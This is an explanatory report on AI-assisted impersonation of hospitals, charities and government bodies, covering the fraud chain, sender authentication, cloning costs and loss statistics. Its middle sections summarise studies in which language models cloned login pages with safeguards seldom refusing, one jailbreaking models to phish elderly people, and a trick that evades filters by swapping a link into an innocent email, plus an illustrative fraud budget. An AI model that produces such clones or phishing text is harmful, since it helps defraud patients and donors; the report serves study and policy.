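# AI-scaled impersonation of trusted institutions and who pays to verify them

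## Trusted institutions, impersonation and who can pay for proof

Impersonation fraud means posing as someone else to obtain money or personal data. Fraudsters often pose as an institution, such as a charity, a hospital or a tax office, because the name alone leads many people to pay, comply or hand over information. The method is much older than the internet, but a good imitation used to take some skill. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now write a convincing letter or web page in seconds, and related tools imitate voices and faces. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) warns that scammers use artificial intelligence to appear as officials on video calls. Meanwhile, hospitals, charities and governments have moved much of their ordinary business to texts and emails, which fraudsters also use.

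A citizen can therefore learn little from how a message looks, so somebody has to check by other means whether it is real. That takes time and money, and although several parties could do it, most would prefer that another did.

### A text about a hospital bill

Suppose a patient of the hospital in Sheridan, Wyoming, gets a text message that appears to come from the hospital's billing office. It lists an overdue balance and includes a link to pay immediately.

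A fraudulent bill or call may not seem odd to a hospital patient. Sheridan Memorial Hospital told patients in *New Digital Statements and Billing for All Sheridan Memorial Health Patients* that from April 2025 their bills would come by email or text unless they opted for paper. It has also hired Revco Solutions to act as an extension of its business office, so a genuine call about a debt may come from another firm's staff. The hospital also warns of fraudsters who send links to fake payment portals, forge its number on caller ID and insist on immediate payment.

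If the text is a fake, it passes through these steps:

1. The fraudster sets up. Researchers at NC State, a university in North Carolina, found that a buyer can get a whole text-fraud operation ready-made, with the code, the web address and the bulk messaging service. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) describes a trade with its own message writers, infrastructure suppliers and money launderers, which runs on rented numbers, disposable SIM cards and shared web hosting.
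2. A phone company carries the message. Some fraudsters avoid even that. PCIJ, the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism, reported on portable devices that act as fake cell towers and slip texts into a genuine sender's existing message thread.
3. The patient reads the text and taps the link. At this point she has a sender's name or number, a few sentences and a web address to go on.
4. The link opens a phishing page, a copy of the hospital's payment portal at an address that some registrar sold and some hosting company serves. The page collects her login, her card number and perhaps a one-time code.
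5. Money leaves her bank. The fraudster may spend it with the stolen card details, or may persuade her to send a transfer herself, which makes it an authorised payment scam. Either way the bank sees the right credentials. In the Philippine case a mother of two had given away a one-time password, and her bank treated the transaction as valid and required her to pay.
6. A second payment firm credits the fraudster's account, and launderers move the money on. The patient still owes the hospital its bill.

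Variants of this fraud are common in American health care. By September 2026, at least 41 health systems had warned patients about messages impersonating MyChart, a patient portal from the software company Epic Systems, according to Daily Voice's *Scammers Target MyChart Patients With Phishing Scheme* (2026). The messages offered a free "Medicare kit" in return for a survey and a small shipping fee. The American Hospital Association (AHA) also passed on examples of emails that linked to a fake MyChart site containing erroneous medical records.

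### Forged, lookalike and hijacked senders

The patient would call all of these fake texts, but how the fraudster was able to use the hospital's name matters a great deal to whoever has to stop them.

In spoofing, the fraudster forges the institution's own address, number or sender name. WGMD's *TidalHealth Warns Community of Scammers Targeting Patients* describes calls that appeared to come from a health system's real phone number. Sender authentication defends against spoofing by checking that a message came from the address, number or name it shows. For email, the institution publishes a DMARC instruction to tell mail providers what to do with messages that fail the checks for its domain (the part of the address after the @). A provider can then reject the forgery before anybody reads it. Phone numbers and text messages need separate systems, and checks inside the phone network can't stop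 a fake cell tower that bypasses it.

A fraudster who registers a domain resembling a hospital's owns it legally and can set up authentication correctly, so he forges nothing and his email passes every check. *PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for detecting phishing emails, reports that 90% of the emails in an open phishing collection came from accounts or domains the attacker controlled, while 10% forged the sender's address. The 90% includes attacker-owned addresses that don't resemble anyone else's. Part of the gap may also exist because mail providers reject many forgeries before they can be collected. Even so, an institution that has dealt only with forged addresses has probably dealt with the smaller part of the fraudulent email it worries about.

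To catch a lookalike, somebody has to notice that the message claims to come from the hospital, look up which addresses the hospital really uses, and see that the message's address is not among them. Liu and colleagues built their detector on this comparison, which depends on a list matching names to official domains that someone has to compile and keep current.

Neither measure helps when the fraudster takes over a genuine account. On the evening of 10 November 2025 an intruder got into Mobile Commons, a company that sends texts for charities and state governments. The NonProfit Times' *Text Phishing Scam Hits As GivingTuesday Approached* reports that the intruder had access for about four hours, apparently through an administrator's login that covered several clients, and that a second attack followed three days later. Recipients got texts claiming that a donation had failed and asking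 them to call a toll-free number, where a recording asked for their card details. New York State's technology office said that around 160,000 of its roughly 188,000 text subscribers received the scam.

Those texts came through the service that the real senders used, so even a perfect authentication system would have approved them and a perfect list would have matched them. Protection had to come from the supplier, through tighter control of administrator logins and faster detection. A donor could still have escaped with a call-back check, by ending the contact and calling the charity on a number found somewhere other than the text.

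### What a passed check proves

*Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current DMARC standard, states that a pass shows only that the owner of a domain authorised its use for that message. A pass does not establish that either the message or the owner can be trusted, though institutions sometimes speak of authenticated email as though it were verified identity. The standard also states that DMARC does not address lookalike domains or misleading display names. Many mail programs show the display name, such as "Sheridan Billing", more prominently than the address.

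The part of an email address before the @ is even weaker evidence of who sent the message. Whoever controls a domain can put anything there, as *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) notes, so a fraudster with a newly bought domain can send mail from an address that begins with the hospital's full name, and that mail will still pass authentication.

So authentication connects a message to an address, but no mail protocol connects that address to the institution the reader has in mind. She might check whether the address contains the hospital's name, but genuine hospitals break this rule. According to Commonwealth Health's *Online Bill Pay*, three Pennsylvania hospitals send their bills from one shared "donotreply" address at the domain rs-enotice, which names none of them, and send their texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers. A careful patient who relied on this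 check would delete the genuine bill and might well pay a fake one from a domain with "hospital" in it.

Confusion over whether a bill is real can last for months. A Californian told the Better Business Bureau (BBB, 2025) that they received a text in September 2025 linking to a medical bill at a web address that began with "stmtpay". A paper bill followed in December. It named an urgent care centre in Woodland Hills that the person could not find online, although a centre of the same name in another city had treated them. They reported a scam and may have been right, but their account does not rule out a real bill from a badly labelled billing office.

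### The parties along the chain

Six parties could pay for proof, and each can act at a different place.

| Party | What it could do at its point in the chain |
|---|---|
| Citizen | Make a call-back check before paying. |
| Institution | Send bills only from addresses and numbers under its own name, publish them, and switch on sender authentication. |
| Intermediary (phone company, mail provider, domain registrar, search engine or platform) | Refuse to carry forged sender names and numbers, and remove lookalike domains and phishing pages. |
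| Payment firm | Compare the name on the receiving account with the name the customer expects, hold an unusual payment, or close the fraudster's account. |
| AI developer | Refuse requests to copy an institution's page or voice, and suspend customers who make such copies in bulk. |
| Taxpayer | Fund a public register of official contact details, police work, or refunds to victims. |

Each action in the table is difficult in practice. A phone company can block a number, but the fraudster has rented others. Aleksandr Nahapetyan, one of the North Carolina researchers, says that when a site or messaging service goes down, the operators "just move on to the next one". AI developers have a different problem, because the request may look innocent. In the attack that Liu and colleagues tested, the user asks a language model for a friendly, personalised invitation email and replaces the link with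 a malicious one afterwards, so a safety filter finds nothing fraudulent in the request. A request to clone a named hospital's payment page should be easier to spot, though website designers make similar requests for legitimate reasons.

The parties also hold different pieces of information. The patient knows whether she has been to the hospital lately, and the hospital knows whether it sent a text. The phone company can see which customer sent it, and the receiving bank knows who opened the account. Any two of these facts together would expose most fakes, but there is usually no quick way to combine them, so the patient has to ring round herself.

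### The cost of checking and the loss when checking fails

People discussing impersonation often conflate fraud loss with the burden of verification. Fraud loss is what the victim, or whoever refunds the victim, loses when a fake succeeds. The verification burden is the time and money people spend checking whether a contact is authentic, plus the genuine messages they miss as a result. Only a few people suffer fraud losses, but nearly everyone who gets a bill by text bears some of the verification burden, including the many who never receive a fake.

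Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, imagined an attack that hits 1% of users each year and takes each victim ten hours to clear up. Spread over all users, that is 36,000 seconds divided by 100 users and 365 days, or just under one second per user per day. Any daily precaution that takes longer than that wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly. Herley concluded that users who ignore security advice are often behaving rationally. His argument relied on the fact that American banks then absorbed almost all the direct losses from stolen passwords. It is weaker for authorised payment scams, in which victims in many countries still bear much of the loss and the sums can be life-changing. The same reasoning still applies, though, in that a check is worth making when the time and money it takes are worth less than the loss it can be expected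 to prevent.

The usual advice is for citizens to do the checking themselves. The FBI tells people to verify callers using publicly available official contact details. Davenport (2026), in *Help*, a newsletter on American medical bills, describes a family in Georgia who received bills by text with a payment link and no invoice, and advises such patients to phone the doctor's office, ask whether it sent the text, and request a paper bill. This is sound advice for one patient with one large bill. But if a hospital texts 20,000 bills a year and every patient phones for ten minutes, patients would spend more than 3,300 hours on the phone, billing staff would spend many of those hours answering, and the hospital would lose much of what it saved on postage. In practice most patients won't phone, so some will lose money to fraud and others will leave genuine bills unpaid.

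When messages are hard to verify, people miss genuine ones, and this harm is easy to overlook. Melear (2026), in *Scammers are making the government harder to trust*, argues that agencies now have trouble convincing Americans that genuine calls and texts come from the government. Scam messages can also do harm when nobody steals anything. Epic Health, a Detroit-area provider with no link to the maker of MyChart, estimated that more than 200 patients went without care in one week because of scam texts during the 2025 government shutdown, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Scam texts linked to government shutdown cause missed care at Epic Health* (2025). Refund rules would not help those patients, since they had no payment to recover.

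An institution can make checking easier by giving up a convenience. The FBI says that police and government authorities never demand payment by phone or text. Someone who knows this can reject such a demand without calling to check. Sheridan's hospital cannot offer its patients a rule that simple, because it sends real bills by text. If it dropped the payment links and asked patients to log in through its own website, it would probably collect some bills more slowly, but its patients would have less to check.

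At present nobody has to make that trade. The hospital decides how to send its bills and the patient has to check them, while the firm that holds the fraudster's account may lose nothing, depending on the country's refund rules. As copying gets cheaper, the question of who should pay for proof is unlikely to be settled without a rule, because the party best placed to prevent a fake is often not the one that loses money to it.

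## What it costs to clone an institution

To send fake bills like the one in the Sheridan example, a fraudster has to pay for several things. AI has made some of them almost free but has barely changed the price of the rest.

| Item | Effect of AI on its cost |
|---|---|
| Fake page | Large. Seconds of computing replace hours of a web developer's work. |
| Text or email | Large. Adding personal details to each message costs a few cents. |
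| Voice | Large. A fraudster can make a human-sounding call without hiring a caller. |
| Domain | None. The registrar charges what it charged before. |
| Hosting | Little. It was already cheap, but providers still remove fraudulent pages. |
| Delivery | Little. Bulk senders charge by the message, and filters still block some. |
| Accounts to receive and move money | Little. Banks check identities and close accounts, and launderers want paying. |

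### The page

Long before language models, fraudsters could copy well-known websites cheaply with phishing kits, which bundle a finished copy of a login page with code that stores whatever victims type in. *PHISHGEN* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which each kit ran on about 47 domains on average. Spreading the work over so many sites made a fake page for a big bank cheap. But people built kits only for institutions they expected to yield enough victims to justify the work, and these probably seldom included county clinics or food banks.

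Ji and colleagues tested how well language models can replace the kit. They sent 14 models about 30,000 requests for copies of the login pages of Amazon, PayPal, Facebook and the bank Wells Fargo. Four of the models were commercial, six were open models that anyone can download, and four were open models that others had altered so they would not refuse. Model safeguards seldom stopped the requests, and 28,121 pages loaded properly.

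Google's Gemini averaged 22 seconds and $0.002 per page, while OpenAI's GPT 5 averaged 93 seconds and $0.71.

The copies were not very good. Ji and colleagues recruited 61 people online and showed them each fake beside the genuine page, without telling them which was which. On a scale from 1 ("not similar at all") to 5 ("nearly identical"), the average score was 2.02, based on a subset of 36 raters that gave every model and company roughly equal weight. The company's name appeared on 84.4% of the fake pages, but only 18.2% had a recognisable logo.

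The researchers also tested whether the pages worked by submitting invented login details and checking for a saved record. Only 38.7% of the pages saved one. The most common fault was a form that appeared to submit the details but stored nothing. Of 64 real kits that criminals had aimed at the same four companies, 57.8% worked.

On average, the models did worse than the kits criminals already have, but a fraudster can choose one of the better models. Three of the 14 beat the kits: GPT 4.1 with 89.7%, Llama 4 with 79.1% and Gemini with 70.9%. The raters also gave GPT 4.1 and Gemini about 3 out of 5. The altered models did badly on both measures, probably because they were small.

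The 57.8% success rate for the kits is probably too low because it counts 13 of the 64 as failures when nobody could test them. Their code still had a blank where the buyer enters an address for the stolen data. Excluding them, 37 of 51 kits worked, or 73%, which is slightly better than Gemini. So the best models roughly match criminals' existing tools at copying a famous login page, and do it for a fraction of a cent.

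It is uncertain how far this applies to a hospital or charity. Ji and colleagues tested only large commercial brands, partly because a model may copy an obscure site badly for lack of training data about it. But a clinic's page is usually plainer than a bank's, and the raters gave their lowest marks to copies of the busiest page, Wells Fargo's. The raters could also compare each copy with the genuine page, while a patient has at best a memory of it. Many patients have never seen their clinic's payment page, and a likeness of 3 out of 5 may be enough to fool them.

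A small institution may also get less help from detection software. Ji and colleagues ran a program that recognises fake pages mainly by their logos. It flagged 53.1% of the kits but only 15.5% of the AI pages, most of which had no proper logo. A local clinic's logo is unlikely to be on such a program's list.

The models in this test are old by now. The newest was a version of GPT 5 from November 2025, and most of the models wrote the code in one go without running it. Coding agents, which are language models that can create files and run programs, should do better. Malloy and Bissyande (2026), in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, asked 40 of them to copy one website five times each. Nine produced a working site every time, and at least 16 never produced one. On a crude score that compared screenshots with the original pixel by pixel and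 set the best copy at 100, four OpenAI models scored between 54 and 100, and no other model passed 31. For the models whose costs could be logged, costs ranged from about $0.02 to $1.70.

A site that runs doesn't necessarily store what victims enter, so these results can't replace the 38.7%. But they suggest that the figure is out of date, and that copying ability was concentrated in a few strong models whose successors are now widely available.

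### The message

AI can also write a fraudulent email at almost no cost, but that alone does not seem to deceive more people. The best evidence comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), in which 7,741 employees of a German university received test phishing emails as part of its security training. For some employees, a language model summarised information about them from the web and then wrote each one an individual email.

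| Type of email | People | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 100 | 24.2% |

AI offered no advantage for generic emails, which most fake bills and donation appeals resemble. It helped with personalising emails at scale, at a cost of about $0.03 per email, or $0.30 per click. The researcher, who spent up to seven minutes on each person, got more than twice the click rate, but each click took about half an hour of skilled labour.

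The gap between 3.7% and 10.0% probably overstates what personalisation adds. Employees without public information could only get a generic email, and they may differ from the others. In small control groups of employees who did have public profiles, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked on generic emails. But the employees knew that test emails were coming, and Czybik and colleagues used only models they could run on their own machines, both of which would tend to lower click rates. A fraudster with a stronger model might well do better than 10%.

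The university had also set its spam filter to let the test emails through, so the experiment measured how persuasive the emails were once they arrived, but not how many the filter would otherwise have blocked.

More personal detail did not always help. The employees with the longest public profiles clicked least. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason, finding that details that were wrong, vague or unsuited to email made people suspicious. The study collected 1,436 ratings of AI-written emails from 180 American workers who knew the emails were fake. Overall, each added level of workplace detail, from the employer's name up to a colleague and a shared project, raised the convincingness score by 2.4 points out of 100 and the odds of saying "I would open the link" by 28%. The workers only stated what they would do, so the survey can't predict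 real clicks.

To match a real patient's experience, a fake clinic needs the name of the patient's doctor and the date of their last visit. These details are rarely on the public web, so the fraudster would have to steal or buy patient records, and AI does not make those any cheaper.

Older people are a natural target for fake clinics and charities. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of the volunteers (11%) clicked. One successful email offered free coffee at an invented charity event. The volunteers had signed up for a study about emails, so they may have been more careful than usual.

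*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher click rates from a 2024 experiment. In it, 54% of recipients clicked on fully automated AI emails, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for a control email. The experiment had only 101 participants across four groups, so the German figures are a better guide to what an ordinary workforce would do.

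### The voice

A fraudster who phones posing as a clinic's billing office only has to sound like a person, because patients don't know the clerk's voice. Current software can do this. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 listeners the openings of 16 scam calls, half in stock AI voices and half in human ones. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and were often fairly confident when they were wrong. Most listeners mistook the voice for human in six of the eight AI clips, and for AI in five of the eight human clips. With so few listeners and only two AI voices, the exact percentage means little, but nothing in the results suggests that people could hear the difference.

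A clone of a particular voice matters when the victim knows the speaker, as with a mayor or a charity's famous patron. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, tested this with 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 American public figures. Each listener heard two clips and decided whether the same person was speaking:

- With two genuine recordings of one person, 69% of judgments were "same".
- With a genuine recording and a clone of that person, 59% were "same".
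- With genuine recordings of two different people of similar background, 26% were "same".

So the clones scored about three quarters of the way between a stranger's voice and the real one. The listener had not recognised the public figure in 78% of the judgments, and colleagues or relatives of the speaker might be harder to fool. Clones did better in an earlier experiment. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that Barrington and colleagues found in 2025 that listeners matched a clone to the real speaker about 80% of the time, and could tell whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. The two experiments used different software and speakers, so the lower figure in the newer one does not mean that clones have got worse.

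All of these listeners heard recordings and could not ask questions. A live call is harder to automate, but Bhatti and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which ViKing, an automated caller built on a language model, got people to reveal sensitive information.

### Domains, delivery and accounts

The other items in the budget are services the fraudster has to buy or steal. PHISHGEN left out hosting, domain registration and the work of staying online after a takedown. These costs recur because a page that a provider removes needs a new address. Buying a ready-made text-fraud operation saves effort, but its suppliers still charge for their services.

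A cheap campaign can fail most easily at delivery, because even a million well-written messages are useless if a phone company or mail provider blocks them. Sending from a hijacked account, like the one at Mobile Commons, solves that problem and saves the fraudster the price of the texts.

Receiving the money is probably the hardest part to automate. The account holder must pass a bank's identity checks, and the bank may close the account as soon as the first victim complains. AI may help forge identity documents, though none of the experiments above tested that.

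### A budget for 1,000 fake clinics and charities

Suppose a fraudster wants to impersonate 1,000 different local clinics and charities, each with its own page and domain, and to send 500 texts in each one's name. The prices for the pages and the wording come from the experiments. The other prices are assumptions, given as round numbers to show proportions, and readers with better figures can replace them.

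| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 working pages | Measured: $0.002 per attempt with Gemini, about 1,420 attempts | $3 |
| 1,000 message texts | Measured: $0.03 each, the price of a personalised email | $30 |
| A person to check each page | Assumed: 5 minutes each at $10 an hour | $833 |
| 1,000 domains | Assumed: $10 each | $10,000 |
| Hosting | Assumed: $1 per page | $1,000 |
| Delivery of 500,000 texts | Assumed: $0.01 each | $5,000 |
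| 50 receiving accounts | Assumed: $300 each, one for every 20 fakes | $15,000 |
| **Total** | | **$31,866** |

That is about $32 per institution. The number of attempts allows for pages that failed in Ji and colleagues' tests. With GPT 5, which cost more and failed more often, the pages would cost about $2,600 instead of $3, but the total would rise by only 8%.

A fraudster working by hand would spend about $81,000 on pages and wording, assuming each page takes one person eight hours at $10 an hour and each text takes the seven minutes the German researcher was allowed. That would bring the total to roughly $112,000, or $112 per institution. On these assumptions, AI removes more than two thirds of the cost of impersonating a small institution.

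AI saves fraudsters almost nothing when they clone a big bank. An $80 page that runs on 47 domains already costs only $1.70 per domain, and AI cuts that to a fraction of a cent. For banks and large retailers, the experiments suggest that AI helps fraudsters mainly through personalised messages and voices. Clinics, parish charities and town halls face a bigger change, because their small size used to give them some protection. A fake clinic that costs $32 pays for itself if one person in 500 loses $32, or $64 if the launderers keep half. That is an ordinary medical co-payment. If the clinic cost $112, that person would have to lose $112 or $224.

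The total is sensitive to the assumed prices. If providers took down every page once and the fraudster replaced each domain and its hosting, it would rise by $11,000. Personalising all 500,000 texts at $0.03 each would add about $15,000, so AI would no longer be a trivial expense. Phone calls are missing from the table because the voice experiments measured deception, not price.

Under most plausible prices, though, AI accounts for very little of the remaining cost. If models were free and made no mistakes, so nobody had to check the pages, the fraudster in this example would save another $866. If AI cost ten times as much, the budget would grow by about $300. Raising the price of a usable bank account from $300 to $1,000 would add $35,000, more than doubling the budget.

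## What impersonation costs citizens in money and time

A fake clinic may cost a fraudster only $32, but the public loses more, and the total is harder to calculate. Victims lose money, and everyone has to spend time checking whether institutions are genuine. American agencies publish figures for the money lost, with large gaps, but not for the time spent checking, so any estimate of that time has to rest on assumptions.

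### Two official counts

People reported losing $3.5 billion to imposters in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the US consumer protection agency. This total is too high as a measure of losses to impersonated institutions, because it also includes losses to people who posed as romantic partners or relatives. Fake government officials took about $920 million of it, and fake businesses, above all fake banks, took nearly $1 billion.

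The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's internet crime complaint centre, lists 32,424 complaints of government impersonation, with losses of $797.9 million. Government Executive's *Scammers posing as federal officials drive complaints up* (2026) gives the FBI's figures for the year before.

| Count | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC: losses to government imposters | $789 million | about $920 million | +17% |
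| FTC: losses to business imposters | $866 million | nearly $1 billion | about +15% |
| FBI: losses to government impersonation | about $405 million | $798 million | +97% |
| FBI: complaints of government impersonation | about 17,300 | 32,424 | +87% |

The FBI and the FTC reported losses of roughly the same size for 2025, but the FBI's figure had nearly doubled in a year, while the FTC's had risen by about a sixth.

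Part of the difference comes from what each agency covers. The FBI's centre takes complaints about crimes that involve the internet, while the FTC takes reports of any consumer fraud, including fraud that happens entirely by phone or post. The counts also overlap, so adding them together would count some victims twice. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress, puts the number of imposter reports in 2025 at over 1 million and lists the FBI's centre among the nearly 180 other sources that feed the FTC's database.

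The agencies also sort complaints differently. The FBI's form doesn't ask victims to choose a type of scam, so analysts read each account and assign one, according to *Consumer Protection Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Many accounts could fit more than one type. A common fraud begins with a fake Microsoft alert on the victim's screen and ends with a call from a fake government official. An analyst might file it under government impersonation or under technical support, a category in which the FBI counted $2.1 billion of losses in 2025. A small change in sorting could shift a large amount of reported losses from one category to another.

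The FBI's figures are weak evidence that government impersonation doubled. The FTC's figures suggest slower but real growth. Reports to the FTC of government imposters rose by 40% in 2025, which the agency attributes partly to fake texts about overdue road tolls. Reports probably rose faster than losses because scammers send toll texts to many people and ask for small sums.

The rise seems to have continued in 2026. The FBI counted nearly 61,000 complaints of police or government impersonation between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion. Subtracting the 2025 figures leaves about 28,500 complaints and $800 million in losses for the first seven months of 2026. If the FBI counted the same way both times, monthly complaints were about 50% higher than in 2025 and monthly losses about 70% higher.

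An average over all these complaints hides big differences between one story and another:

| What the fraudster claims | Complaints, January 2025 to July 2026 | Losses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passport or licence needs renewing | 496 | $348,000 | $700 |
| The victim missed jury duty or a court date | 6,833 | nearly $36 million | $5,300 |
| A doctor's or other practitioner's medical licence is at risk | 3,322 | over $37 million | $11,100 |
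| A foreign government is pursuing the victim | 1,809 | over $140 million | $77,400 |

Most complaints fall outside the table and involve a general accusation of crime. Threats to foreign nationals and ethnic communities cost the most per victim, and the FBI notes that they are hard to verify because the officials being impersonated are overseas. A renewal fee is an ordinary payment, and the average loss from these scams is small. A fake hospital bill is more like a renewal fee than a threat of extradition.

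### Hospitals and charities

Neither the FBI nor the FTC publishes a national figure for hospital impersonation. The FBI's list of crime types has no entry for hospitals or health insurers, so the FBI probably counts a complaint from a patient who paid a fake bill under "phishing/spoofing", a category with 191,561 complaints and $216 million in losses in 2025. The FBI has warned that fraudsters pose as health insurers to target Chinese speakers in the United States, but its report gives no separate total for these scams. The FTC's public record on health insurance consists of court cases. In April 2026, for example, it sued the operators of Innovative Partners, alleging that they impersonated the government and large insurers to sell health plans that covered less than promised.

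The FBI's table has a line for charities, with only 662 complaints and $7.9 million in losses in 2025. The category may mix invented charities with copies of real ones. These low figures are poor evidence that charity impersonation is rare, because many victims will never find out. Donors expect nothing in return, so someone who gives $30 to a fake food bank has no missing parcel or unpaid bill to reveal the fraud.

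A hospital or charity regulator can't use national statistics to work out how often fraudsters impersonate the bodies it oversees. It would have to ask those bodies to log the reports they receive directly from patients and donors.

### What goes unreported

Most victims of fraud don't report it to any authority. In its yearly report on older consumers, the FTC (2025) tried to estimate the unreported losses. It relied mainly on a study that searched the FTC's complaint database for customers from nine of the agency's own court cases. In cases where the average loss was under $1,000, 2.0% of the victims had complained, compared with 6.7% in cases with larger average losses.

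The FTC divided the losses reported in 2024 by these rates. It had no good evidence for losses of $10,000 or more, because none of the nine cases had an average loss that high. It therefore made two calculations, one that applied the 6.7% rate to these victims too and another that assumed they had all reported.

| Size of loss | Reported in 2024 | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | $7.7 billion (2.0% report) | $7.7 billion (2.0% report) |
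| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | $11.8 billion (6.7% report) | $11.8 billion (6.7% report) |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | $176 billion (6.7% report) | $11.8 billion (all report) |
| **All fraud** | **$12.8 billion** | **$196 billion** | **$31 billion** |

Nearly all of the gap between $31 billion and $196 billion comes from the assumption about how often people report large losses. The low estimate is certainly too low, because some people who lose their savings are too ashamed to tell anyone. But someone who has lost $50,000 has more reason to report it than someone who has lost $1,500, so the high estimate may be too high. Actual losses are thus between about 2.4 and 15 times reported losses, and the FTC has no evidence that would narrow the range much.

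The FTC estimates that people over 60 lost $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, again roughly 2 to 15 times reported losses, which are about $5.3 billion on the same basis. Comparing the estimate with the lower figure of $2.4 billion in reported losses gives a misleading multiple of 4 to 34, because that figure leaves out FBI data and all reports that don't give the victim's age, while the estimate allows for both.

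Other estimates do little to narrow the FTC's range. Bagdoyan cites a 2015 Justice Department estimate that 15% of fraud victims tell the police, and a study that found about 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) puts the cost of online scams and crimes at $119 billion a year or more. That figure comes from a campaign group, and although it falls well within the FTC's range, the range is so wide that almost any estimate would.

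Bagdoyan found that at least 13 US federal agencies work against scams, but they have no common definition of a scam, and there is no government-wide estimate of how many scams occur or what they cost. The GAO had asked three of the agencies to produce one. The FBI refused, saying the work would divert resources from law enforcement, and suggested that agencies with a statistical or consumer protection role should lead. The FTC pointed to the estimates it already makes. The FBI did compile its own total when the GAO asked for it, counting about 589,000 complaints and $10.55 billion in losses in 2023, so a government-wide estimate seems feasible, at least for reported scams.

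Reporting fraud is also becoming riskier. In July 2026 the FBI warned that fraudsters were impersonating its complaint centre, using a copy of its website and AI-generated videos in which a senior FBI official appeared to invite victims to file complaints. In another version, a supposed FBI agent contacts someone who has already been defrauded and sends a link to "update" their report. Victims who hear of this may well decide not to report, and the official counts would then miss even more cases.

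### Who loses most

People over 60 made about a quarter of the government impersonation complaints the FBI received in 2025 but accounted for more than half of the money lost. They made 8,628 complaints and lost $413 million, or about $48,000 each. Other complainants, including those who gave no age, lost about $16,000 each.

The FTC found that older people, relative to their numbers, report losing money to fraud less often than younger adults and more often report a fraud they spotted in time, so they aren't easier to fool in general. Government impersonation is one of the exceptions, and older people were 36% more likely than younger ones to report a loss to it. They also have more to lose. In 2024, 5% of older people's loss reports involved more than $100,000, but those reports made up 68% of the money they reported losing.

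The FTC's *False alarm, real scam* (2025) counted 8,269 older people who lost $10,000 or more to business or government imposters in 2024, up from 1,790 in 2020. Reports of losses over $100,000 rose nearly sevenfold over the same period. These frauds usually begin with a false warning, for example that someone is using the victim's account or has linked their Social Security number to a crime. The caller then suggests moving the money to "protect" it. The FTC observes that people who believe they are fixing a problem often lose everything they can access. Because these frauds exploit caution, general advice to be more careful might even help the fraudsters.

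The statistics may also miss the oldest victims most often. A relative, carer or other third party filed about 16% of the reports the FTC received directly about people aged 80 and over, compared with 2% to 6% for other age groups. The median loss in those third-party reports was $6,000, against $1,650 for all loss reports in that age group. Some large losses probably come to light only because a son or daughter happens to look at the bank statements, and others probably never do.

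### How much of the loss involves AI

The FBI's 2025 report was its first to count complaints with AI-related information. It recorded 22,364 of them, with $893 million in losses, about 4% of all the losses in the report. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. People over 60 lost $352 million of the $893 million, according to *New FBI Report* (2026) from AARP, the American organisation for older people.

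Very little of this money went to fake institutions:

| FBI crime type, 2025 | All complaints | Complaints that mention AI | Share | Losses in those complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million |
| Phishing/spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million |
| Charity | 662 | 19 | 2.9% | $0.5 million |

Complaints to the FBI about government impersonation grew by about 15,000 between 2024 and 2025. Government Executive describes the rise as part of a surge in impersonation fuelled by AI voice and messaging tools, but the FBI's numbers can't confirm that. Only 260 of the 2025 complaints mention AI, and the FBI has no such count for earlier years, so there is no trend to compare with the rise.

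But the 0.8% is also a poor measure of how often fraudsters use AI, because it depends on what victims notice. A patient can't see whether a language model wrote a fake bill or built the page behind it, and people in the earlier listening tests could not reliably distinguish AI voices from human ones. Victims are most likely to mention AI after seeing an odd video of a celebrity or hearing a relative's cloned voice, and these tricks are more common in investment and family-emergency scams than in fake bills. Victims of investment fraud tied AI to $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses, which the FBI regards as a sign that many don't realise AI was involved.

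That reasoning is plausible but can't be tested with complaint data, since the count would be low whether victims missed the AI or the fraudsters didn't use it. The count could also be too high. Some victims will blame AI for a call that a skilled human made, and an investment scam that sold a supposed AI trading program might count as "AI-related" even if the fraudsters used no AI.

The cost experiments are more informative. They suggest that AI makes little difference to a generic text about a road toll, and toll texts contributed to the growth the FTC saw in 2025. AI should matter most for fake clinics and local charities, where it removes most of the cost of copying, but neither agency counts these cases properly. The claim that AI has already caused a large share of the losses to fake institutions is therefore unproven. To test it, investigators would need to examine the pages, scripts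 and recordings that fraudsters used rather than ask victims to guess whether AI was involved.

### The price of checking

Suppose an American adult gets two contacts a week that might not come from the institution they claim to, and spends three minutes checking each. That takes 5.2 hours a year. If all of the roughly 260 million American adults did the same, and their time were worth $20 an hour, the checking would cost about $27 billion a year, or $104 per person. The number of contacts, the time per check and the hourly value are all assumptions.

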